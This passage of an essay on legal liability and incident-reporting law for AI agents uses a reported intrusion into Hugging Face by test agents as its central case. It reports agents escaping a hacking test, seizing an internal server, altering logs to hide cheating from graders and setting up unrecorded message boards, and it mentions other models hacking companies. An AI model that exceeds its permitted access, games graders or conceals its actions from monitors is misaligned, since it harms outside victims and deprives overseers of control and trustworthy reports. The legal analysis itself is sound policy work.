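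If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would probably escape vicarious liability when its model caused harm by pursuing a goal that it acquired in training and that the developer never intended. This would be odd, because that is arguably the more alarming failure. The outcome would also depend on why the agent acted, which is often the question investigators are least able to answer. A developer facing a claim for billions would have a strong incentive to argue that its model had been pursuing an unintended goal.

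### The argument for strict liability

OpenAI responded to California that every major laboratory has found the same problem. This helps OpenAI in a negligence case, because it suggests that even careful developers lose control of agents. But it also supports the argument that developers should be liable even if they were careful.

US courts already apply strict liability to some activities, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. They usually ask whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil thinks that developing the most advanced AI models qualifies. OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless, and the agents still broke into another company. If this danger remains even when developers take reasonable care, a rule that makes them liable only for failing to take such care leaves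 victims to bear the losses.

The incentives that each rule creates strengthen the argument. Suppose a hacking test is worth $20 million to a laboratory. Even with every precaution a court would consider reasonable, the test has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2.5 billion of damage, so the average harm to others is $25 million. The laboratory's engineers have an idea for a new monitoring system that would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 0.4 per cent, reducing the average harm to $10 million. No outsider knows that such a system is possible, so no court would call the laboratory careless for not building it.

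| Laboratory's choice | Average harm to others | Laboratory's average gain under negligence | Laboratory's average gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test without the new system | $25 million | $20 million | −$5 million |
| Test with the new system | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Cancel the test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory earns most by not building the monitoring system under negligence, but by building it under strict liability, which is also the best choice for society as a whole. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to understand monitoring systems, because the laboratory has to pay for the harm whether or not it built one. That is an advantage in a field where developers know far more than any judge. The figures assume that the laboratory could pay $2.5 billion, so Weil would require developers to carry insurance.

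Bills in Rhode Island and New York would impose a more limited version. According to Weil, they would apply when an AI system does something for which a human would be liable. If the user, or a firm that adapted the model, had intended the conduct or been careless about it, the developer would not automatically have to pay. If nobody else was at fault, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. In the blackout, the laboratory would pay if the contractor had behaved sensibly and the agent had opened the breakers anyway.

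### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability might discourage laboratories from testing how dangerous a model is before they release it, although society wants them to do so. Weil can answer that a developer who skips the test will also be strictly liable if the released model later causes harm, so a useful test still saves it money. This answer works well for harm that an agent causes by itself, but less well for misuse, because the user who ordered the attack might then bear the liability. A laboratory might avoid a risky test if it had to pay for every accident during testing but for few of the crimes after release. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by making the developer's liability for misuse depend partly on how thoroughly it had tested the model.

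Another worry is that liability has no upper limit. An error that a large laboratory could survive might bankrupt a university or a small firm, and fear of this could leave AI development to a few rich companies. However, strict liability normally covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable if the tiger bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over its water bowl. Strict liability for AI could similarly be limited to harm from agents that attack computers or disrupt physical systems, leaving an assistant's bad tax advice to ordinary law. Legislators could also cap damages, although victims would then bear any losses above the cap.

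The argument for keeping the negligence standard is strongest when ordinary care would have prevented the accident. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area. The chemical had leaked from a tank car, and the court reasoned that negligence law could deal with the leak if carelessness had caused it. The Hugging Face intrusion now looks somewhat similar, because OpenAI's later report suggests that keeping the tests suspended would have prevented it. In July the intrusion had seemed to show that reasonable precautions fail. It is therefore a weaker example for Weil now than when he wrote.

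His wider argument still holds, because outsiders could recognise the possible carelessness only after OpenAI had spent weeks investigating itself and published the results. A plaintiff facing a secretive company, or one whose logs had expired, might never learn enough to prove negligence. On balance, strict liability seems justified in a limited form that covers serious physical harm an agent causes on its own. Courts could probably handle smaller incidents like this one under negligence. Hugging Face might not gain much from strict liability, since the traditional rule covers physical harm and the company lost data, credentials and staff time.

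### The argument over the word "rogue"

In his statement on the attack, Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Calling the agents "rogue" puts the focus on them and leaves out the managers. People at OpenAI decided to run the tests without the usual cyber safeguards, to give the agents tasks that no model had ever solved, and to restart the tests after the server takeover.

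The word "rogue" also matters in law, because an employer can often escape liability for what an employee does for his own purposes. A jury that thinks of the agents as rogue employees may feel that they let OpenAI down, as the second bouncer did the nightclub.

OpenAI has called the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed", and nothing published so far contradicts that. After OpenAI's admission, both Anthropic and Google disclosed unauthorised access during security tests, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Similar trouble at laboratories with different managers suggests that OpenAI's culture is not the whole explanation. Engineers do not yet know how to train a capable agent to stay reliably within its instructions, and a court order would not give them a way to do so.

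These two accounts are compatible. Nobody at OpenAI intended the attack, but perhaps its managers should have expected something like it. A widespread technical problem is widely known, which gives each laboratory more reason to be careful. It is still unclear how much worse OpenAI's practices were than its competitors'. To judge this from Bonta's figure of 80 incidents, we would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and have comparable figures from other laboratories. His explanation would be much more convincing if OpenAI lost control of its agents ten times as often per test as its competitors did.

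### When a human user is the attacker

British Columbia has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco over a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge. A person carried out the shooting, so the case does not raise the question of whether a machine can intend harm. According to Bot Mutiny, the province alleges that the company could have prevented the shooting by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) describes the allegation as one of failing to report violent activity on the service.

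AB 316 would matter little here, because OpenAI can blame the shooter without arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The province's claim depends on what the company knew, whether it had a duty to tell anyone, and whether a warning would have stopped the attack. Even if OpenAI staff read the conversations and understood the danger, the province still has to show that police would have had the grounds and the time to act.

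A duty of care may be the hardest part to prove. US law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but it makes exceptions for certain relationships. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. ChatGPT bears some comparison to a therapist because people also tell it about their private lives. However, a therapist knows each patient and is trained to judge threats. An AI company serves far more people and relies mostly on automated filters. If a service had 500 million users and its filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them, it would produce 50,000 false alarms.

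A reasonable duty might therefore begin only when a human reviewer has read the conversations and found a credible threat. That would spare the police most false alarms. It could also encourage companies to employ fewer reviewers, because they would have no duty over conversations nobody had read. A court could limit this by asking whether the company's system for reviewing flagged accounts was reasonable. But a stricter duty to review would mean strangers read more private conversations, including those of people writing crime novels or describing their own fear of violence.

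Three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University concern ChatGPT's own part in the crime. In October OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss them, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The second argument matters because strict liability for defects applies only to products. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal.

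OpenAI's argument about factual information is fairly strong when a chatbot repeats what any library could supply, since holding OpenAI liable for that would also make publishers liable for their readers' crimes. The argument is weaker if a user stated a plan to kill and the chatbot helped improve it. Florida's attorney general has brought a broader case over ChatGPT that includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). That suit names Altman personally, as British Columbia's does, whereas LASST and California have so far named only the company and its foundation. California has left room to identify 100 more defendants later.

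## Several possible culprits, or damage beyond a company's means

OpenAI and Tesla never disputed whose system was involved. After a larger disaster, investigators might narrow the source to three developers but be unable to determine which one was responsible.

Suppose the contractor in the hypothetical blackout used software that sent each job to whichever of three developers' models was cheapest at the time. The software kept no record of its choices, the providers have deleted their logs, and the agent went offline before anyone could test for a model fingerprint. The contractor has almost no money. The victims can show that one of the three models opened the breakers, but they normally have to prove which developer caused the harm. If the three are equally likely, each developer can truthfully say that its model probably didn't do it.

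### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

California's highest court has relaxed this requirement twice. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail fired towards a companion who was in plain view. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held each hunter liable for all of the damage unless he could prove that the shot was not his. It reasoned that both had been careless towards the victim, and that both might escape liability if he had to prove which one hit him. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

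Under the same rule, each of the three developers would owe full compensation for the blackout unless it could clear itself, and the victims could collect from whichever could pay. This would give each developer a strong reason to keep its logs, since it could use them to show that none of its sessions sent the commands.

However, the rule applies only if every defendant was careless. Two of the three developers had nothing to do with the grid that night. The comparison with the hunter who missed would hold only if they had also put the grid at risk, for example by selling an untested model for utility work. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly and found no danger would be more like a hunter who never fired.

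The second case concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES while pregnant. About 200 companies had made the drug from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could identify whose product her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a majority of the Supreme Court of California declined to use the hunters' rule because the company responsible might not be among the five defendants. It created market-share liability instead. If a plaintiff sues companies that together made a substantial share of the drug, each pays a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the dose. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

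In the blackout, the contractor's bills might show that 50 per cent of its jobs went to the first developer, 30 per cent to the second and 20 per cent to the third. If the damages were $900 million, the developers would pay $450 million, $270 million and $180 million respectively.

This division would be much less fair than it was for DES. The pills were interchangeable, so a company's share of sales was a reasonable guide to its share of the harm. AI models can behave differently on the same task, and the one that handled 20 per cent of the jobs might be the only one that would ever open forty substations without requesting approval. If the developers had kept the versions in use that night, investigators could give all three models the same task many times and adjust the shares based on the results. If one of the three was an open-weight model that thousands of people ran privately, with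 no billing records, nobody could calculate the shares.

The DES rule also relied on averaging over thousands of patients, so that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. After a single blackout, two developers would pay for harm they did not cause, with no later cases to offset the error. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury, and this objection is stronger for a one-off disaster.

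Dividing liability by market share also weakens the incentive to be careful. If the third developer spends money on safety and prevents its model from causing a $900 million blackout, it saves only $180 million, because the other two would have paid the rest. The incentive is still stronger than if the victims could sue nobody, since the developer would then save nothing.

The judges in *Sindell* also discussed an earlier federal case, in which blasting caps had injured thirteen children and the defendants were six companies that made up almost the entire US industry. The federal court was willing to treat the companies as jointly controlling the risk, partly because they had left some safety work to their trade association. Three large AI laboratories are closer in number to those six companies than to the 200 in *Sindell*. But if courts treated shared safety work as a reason for joint liability,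 laboratories would have a reason to avoid working together on safety.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) addresses another difficulty for victims, that the developer holds most of the evidence. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, including software and AI systems that customers use over the internet. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable however careful it was. According to the directive's introductory notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and AI developers will probably use this defence often.

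Suppose a man on a home ventilator dies in a European blackout and his widow sues one developer. She must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the grid company's record of the commands. The court must then order the developer to disclose its relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If it does, but the records are too complex for her to prove her case, she needs to show only that the product was likely defective and that the defect likely caused the death. The court must then presume both, though the developer can try to prove otherwise.

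A developer whose logs have expired may have nothing to disclose, and it is unclear whether a court would treat that as a failure to disclose. The presumptions may also help little when there are three equally likely suspects, because a one-in-three chance is hard to call likely. But if the widow can show that several companies are liable, she can collect the full amount from any of them. A hacker's part in the blackout would not reduce what they owe her.

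Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the Directive. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. Neither a shop that lost two days' sales nor Hugging Face would receive compensation under it.

### A model that never left the laboratory

If an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face attack killed someone in Europe, the Directive might not apply.

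A company that develops a product for its own use still counts as a manufacturer, but it is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if the company had not already placed it on the market.

This definition might cover a laboratory in Paris that tests a prototype on its own servers. The victim's family could argue that the test was the first use, and that research by a commercial company is a commercial activity. The laboratory would reply that a company tests a product before putting it into service. A laboratory in California whose agents break into a German hospital has a better defence, because it can say that it used the model in California and only the damage occurred in the EU. The family could answer that the agents were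 working inside a German computer.

The text is unclear on both cases, but the laboratories' reading seems more natural, since the text's examples of products put into service are lifts, machinery and medical devices. That reading could leave a serious gap, because laboratories sometimes reduce a model's safeguards for internal tests.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped here. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* explains that the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that a person's or company's fault led an AI system to cause damage. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A victim of a prototype therefore has to rely mainly on national law.

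### When several systems each contributed

Several companies' agents may also have caused the blackout together, each passing part of the job to the next. How to trace who caused an outcome across such a chain "remains largely open", according to *Auditable Agents* (2026).

Even with a complete record, someone has to decide how much each system contributed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), propose a formula:

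degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one cause. Suppose two agents simultaneously tell the same substation to shut down, and either command would have been enough. A simple test that clears an agent if the harm would have happened without its command would clear both, because removing either command alone would not have prevented the shutdown. Under the formula, each command becomes decisive if we take away the other. That is one change, so k is 1 and each agent's degree of responsibility is one half.

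The degrees need not add up to 1, so a court could not apportion damages simply by multiplying the total by each degree. If shutting down the substation had required both commands, for example, each agent would have a degree of 1, because removing either command would have prevented the shutdown.

The formula also leaves out what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame: the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they believe before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold it, each has a degree of blame of one tenth. A court may care more about what a person should have believed. Neither measure accounts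 for intentions or for what else the person could have done.

Small changes to the definition of a cause can greatly change how much responsibility each party is assigned. In simulations with a card game, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found that correcting two flaws in a standard definition changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method.

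### Testing the formula on groups of agents

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that applies the formula to groups of agents. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on. The system ignores commands that had no effect on the accident, calculates degrees for the rest, and reruns the episode without each supposed cause to check that the risk falls. It also checks whether each agent broke a duty set for it in advance, so an agent can be a cause without being at fault.

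Du and Chen compared it with other methods on two sets of failures. One came from language models working together on maths problems, and the other from simulated accidents based on 42 public records of real robot accidents. The error measures how far a method's answers were from the correct degrees, so lower is better:

| Method | Maths problems | Simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model to name the culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
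| Removing one action at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values (each agent's average contribution across different groupings) | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita | 0.159 | 0.000 |

When two commands were each enough to cause an accident, Audita assigned half the blame to each. A language model that has to name one culprit cannot split the blame. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models named a culprit every time, even though "none" was an option.

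The perfect score shows that Audita does the calculation properly, but not that its formula divides responsibility fairly, because the correct answers came from the same definition of responsibility that the software uses. The verdicts also depend heavily on the duties. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Lawyers would still have to argue about what each company should have done.

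Being able to rerun the episode also matters. On 184 ordinary logs that nobody could rerun, a simplified version of Audita picked the right agent 40.8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for the language models. Investigators of a real blackout might be unable to rerun the episode if the provider had withdrawn the model. Audita also misses anything that agents say outside the recorded channel, and OpenAI's agents set up their own message boards.

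### Harm that no company could pay for

Identifying the developer and its share of responsibility is of limited use if the damage far exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion, the developer has $50 billion in assets, and there is a 50 per cent chance that investigators trace the disaster to it. The developer's expected payment is $25 billion, or 2.5 per cent of the harm.

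| Situation | Most the victims can collect | Expected liability | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $50 billion | $25 billion | 2.5% |
| Tracing is certain | $50 billion | $50 billion | 5% |
| Developer also has $10 billion of insurance | $60 billion | $30 billion | 3% |
| Developer could pay everything | $1 trillion | $500 billion | 50% |

Perfect tracing would only double the figure, so at this scale the developer's limited means matter much more than the difficulty of attribution. A safeguard that cut the chance of the disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would be worth $500 million to society, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $12.5 million. The developer has other reasons to avoid a disaster, such as its reputation and its employees' consciences, but the savings on damages alone would not justify spending $20 million on the safeguard.

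### Charging for the disaster in advance

Weil proposes that courts use smaller incidents to make developers pay for the larger risks they took. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm that OpenAI could easily pay for, but agents in a similar escape might have attacked critical infrastructure. A court could add punitive damages in proportion to the part of that risk that was too large to insure.

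To see how large the award might be, suppose that a laboratory's tests have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a small intrusion and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The laboratory could pay $50 billion and has no insurance, which leaves $950 billion unpaid. The average unpaid harm is 0.01 per cent of that, or $95 million a year. Since a small intrusion happens only once in 100 years on average, the court would have to charge $9.5 billion each time:

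$95 million ÷ 0.01 = $9.5 billion

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and if a court overestimated the chance of disaster tenfold, its award would be ten times too high. Weil accepts that the risk in the Hugging Face case may have been small, since the agents' actions seemed aimed only at getting the test answers.

US law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the small intrusion did $10 million of damage, a $9.5 billion award would be 950 times the compensation. Punitive damages also usually require serious misconduct, so a careful developer would not owe them even if its tests were very dangerous.

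Awards of this size would also make prompt admissions like OpenAI's less likely. Courts could reduce the award for a company that came forward, but then the company would no longer pay for the full risk.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance from when they first use a model internally, or even earlier. The insurance would then cover tests like the one that led to the July attack, whereas most AI rules apply only once a company releases a model. Insurance would help most with medium-sized disasters. If a laboratory with $200 million in assets caused $5 billion of damage, its victims could recover 4 per cent of their losses without insurance, but all of them if the laboratory had enough cover. An insurer could also inspect the laboratory and charge more for careless testing, so the developer would pay for some of the risk before anything went wrong.

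Insurance can encourage laboratories to be careful only if insurers can judge the risk. Motor insurers set prices using data from millions of past accidents, but there have been few serious AI incidents, and each new model may behave differently. If careful and careless laboratories pay the same premiums, insurance could even weaken the incentive to be careful.

A trillion-dollar disaster is too large for any insurer. The losses could also be correlated, because one flaw in a popular model might cause thousands of accidents on the same day. Weil acknowledges that some risks cannot be insured, so he combines insurance with punitive damages.

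### A shared fund, as for nuclear power

US nuclear operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds one operator's insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

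A similar fund for AI could solve the problem of the three developers. The nuclear scheme pays whether the operator, the builder or a supplier was at fault. An AI fund could pay as soon as investigators had shown that some member's model caused the harm, so victims would not have to wait until they identified which one. If ten developers each promised up to $10 billion, the fund could pay up to $100 billion, a tenth of the damage in the trillion-dollar example.

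If AI laboratories pooled their liability, careful members would help pay for damage caused by careless ones, but this would also give them a reason to watch each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI laboratories could do the same, but they would have to show competitors their closely guarded methods for testing models.

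A cap on liability is also a subsidy. Victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap, so a developer has less reason to prevent the worst disasters. The nuclear industry accepted a duty to pay in exchange for its cap, but AI developers might get one without giving up much, since bankruptcy already limits what they can lose.

Promises to pay after a disaster may be worth less in AI than in nuclear power. After an accident at one reactor, the others can usually keep selling electricity. After an AI disaster, governments might shut down every similar model, and the developers would lose their income just when they had to pay. Collecting the money in advance would be safer, but $10 billion is a lot to charge each developer for a disaster that may never happen.

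The fund would also have to decide whether to compensate the victims of an unknown attacker who used an open-weight model from a non-member. If it refused, victims with nobody to sue would get nothing. The EU's Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for such victims, and for those whose defendant is insolvent, preferably without using public money. It does not require these schemes or specify which companies should pay for them.

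## Laws that require incident reports

A compensation fund could pay victims only after someone showed that a member's model caused the harm. Reporting laws are meant to make developers give that information to a government within days, without a lawsuit. California and the European Union already have such laws for the most advanced AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

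| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which usually means death or injury | Essentially the same | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days |
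| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in a 24-hour case | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Contents | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether the model was in internal use | Similar to California's | Relevant information and possible corrective measures, to which the code adds a chain of events and a root cause analysis |
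| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 also has a 72-hour reporting deadline and essentially the same trigger as California's law, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first US law to require outside safety auditors.

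The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets the specific deadlines. Once a company that has signed the code learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties cover a model's whole life, including development, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

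Penalties under these laws differ greatly. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

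### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

California's law covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

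The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. Two facts support applying it: OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to alter their logs, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were hiding their cheating from automated graders, and that this doesn't show a catastrophe had become more likely. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta think no escape from a test environment has clearly met it so far.

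Even a qualifying incident could have stayed secret for days. OpenAI linked itself to the intrusion on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 23 July under a 72-hour rule like New York's, by 25 July under the EU code, and by 4 August under California's law. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear, pointing out that the intrusion caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

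OpenAI's critics could argue that taking private data breaches a fundamental right. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, which uses the same term "serious incident", makes that argument harder. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that an infringement is reportable only if it significantly interferes with protected rights on a large scale. Five datasets, apparently all connected with a hacking test, hardly fit that description. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission accepts an indirect causal link. If a criminal later used one of the stolen credentials to shut down a hospital, the original intrusion might become reportable.

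It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a laboratory's internal tests. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Some experts think this exemption means the Act does not apply here, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagrees and says the Act can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, so it would struggle to describe that model's part as pre-market research. It could more easily make that argument about the unreleased prototype, so the case for a duty to report would be weaker if a prototype broke into a company alone.

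### What companies told Brussels

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. So OpenAI seems to have met the code's five-day deadline, if a briefing counts as an initial report.

In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was investigating both companies. According to Hardwareluxx, the office judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient and demanded details about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. At that point it had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

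In September independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI responded that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. That may be right, although an attempt that did no damage would probably not count as a serious incident anyway.

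Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a serious incident report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. Both seem to rely on the same remarks by the Commission, which did not say when any report had arrived or which article of the Act it came under. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the filing.

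California's system will also reveal little about individual cases. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary that anonymises and combines the details.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have escaped. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to immediately disclose any incident involving their models and to remedy harm quickly. According to Hoefer, it also chose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Because no statute backs the demand, it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored it.

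Three federal agencies followed with voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train or test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). As Hoefer explains, the practices define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

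This definition would have covered OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken control of an internal server without permission. If it had told the agencies that day, officials would already have had the report when Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that unknown agents had attacked it. They could have asked OpenAI about the attack immediately, four days before the companies made the link themselves.

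One weakness of the definition is that it excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, for example through an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads. In the hypothetical blackout, investigators may need weeks to find out whether someone planted an instruction in the maintenance ticket. A developer that waited for their answer before deciding whether it had a control incident would report far too late. It would be better for developers to report the incident first and classify it afterwards.

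The practices also recommend that developers fix their controls before restarting a system. Following this advice could have delayed OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July.

Federal policy could also weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order discourages states from regulating AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes it as a threat to SB 53. If a uniform national policy replaced the state laws and kept only voluntary practices, developers in the United States would have no AI-specific duty to report incidents.

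### The clock starts when somebody notices

A short reporting deadline does little good until someone discovers the incident. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the few days that followed.

OpenAI proposed a partial solution in August, when it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Engadget considered this a reversal, because OpenAI had opposed an earlier state bill. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* considers it more a change of emphasis. The proposal would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but not spam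 on a public wiki or visa applications on a government website, because neither exposes confidential information.

The EU code lists monitoring public forums and software repositories as an optional way for companies to look for signs of how people use their models. Hennis points out that this could have uncovered the wiki.

Developers have more trouble discovering an incident when an outside tester runs the model. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A reporting law aimed at developers should require their testers to tell them about incidents promptly. Otherwise, the developer's reporting period may start long after the damage.

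Victims have their own reporting duties, which begin sooner. According to Mondaq, EU data protection law normally requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of learning of it, whether or not a human caused it. NIS2, an EU law on the security of essential services, requires an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

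Suppose the blackout hit a European grid. The grid company would have to send its warning the next day, even if it did not know who was responsible. The developer's two-day deadline would not have started, because the developer would not know that its model was involved. If the regulator that received the warning passed it to the AI Office, the office could ask every large provider to save its logs from that night and search them for the breaker commands. A match would start the developer's deadline. Neither reporting duty alone would make the companies compare records, so officials would have to arrange that in advance.

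A victim that suspects a particular developer has few formal ways to report its suspicion. The AI Act's public complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, according to Help Net Security. Companies that build products on such a model can use a separate channel, but a hospital attacked by a model might not qualify. Employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Someone who had seen the agents' message board in May could have used a tool like this without knowing about Hugging Face.

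### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues say that to explain an agent's behaviour, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. Each can contain information that the others lack. In May 2025 xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed a change to the model's standing instructions. Investigators would need a dated record of those instructions to check that explanation.

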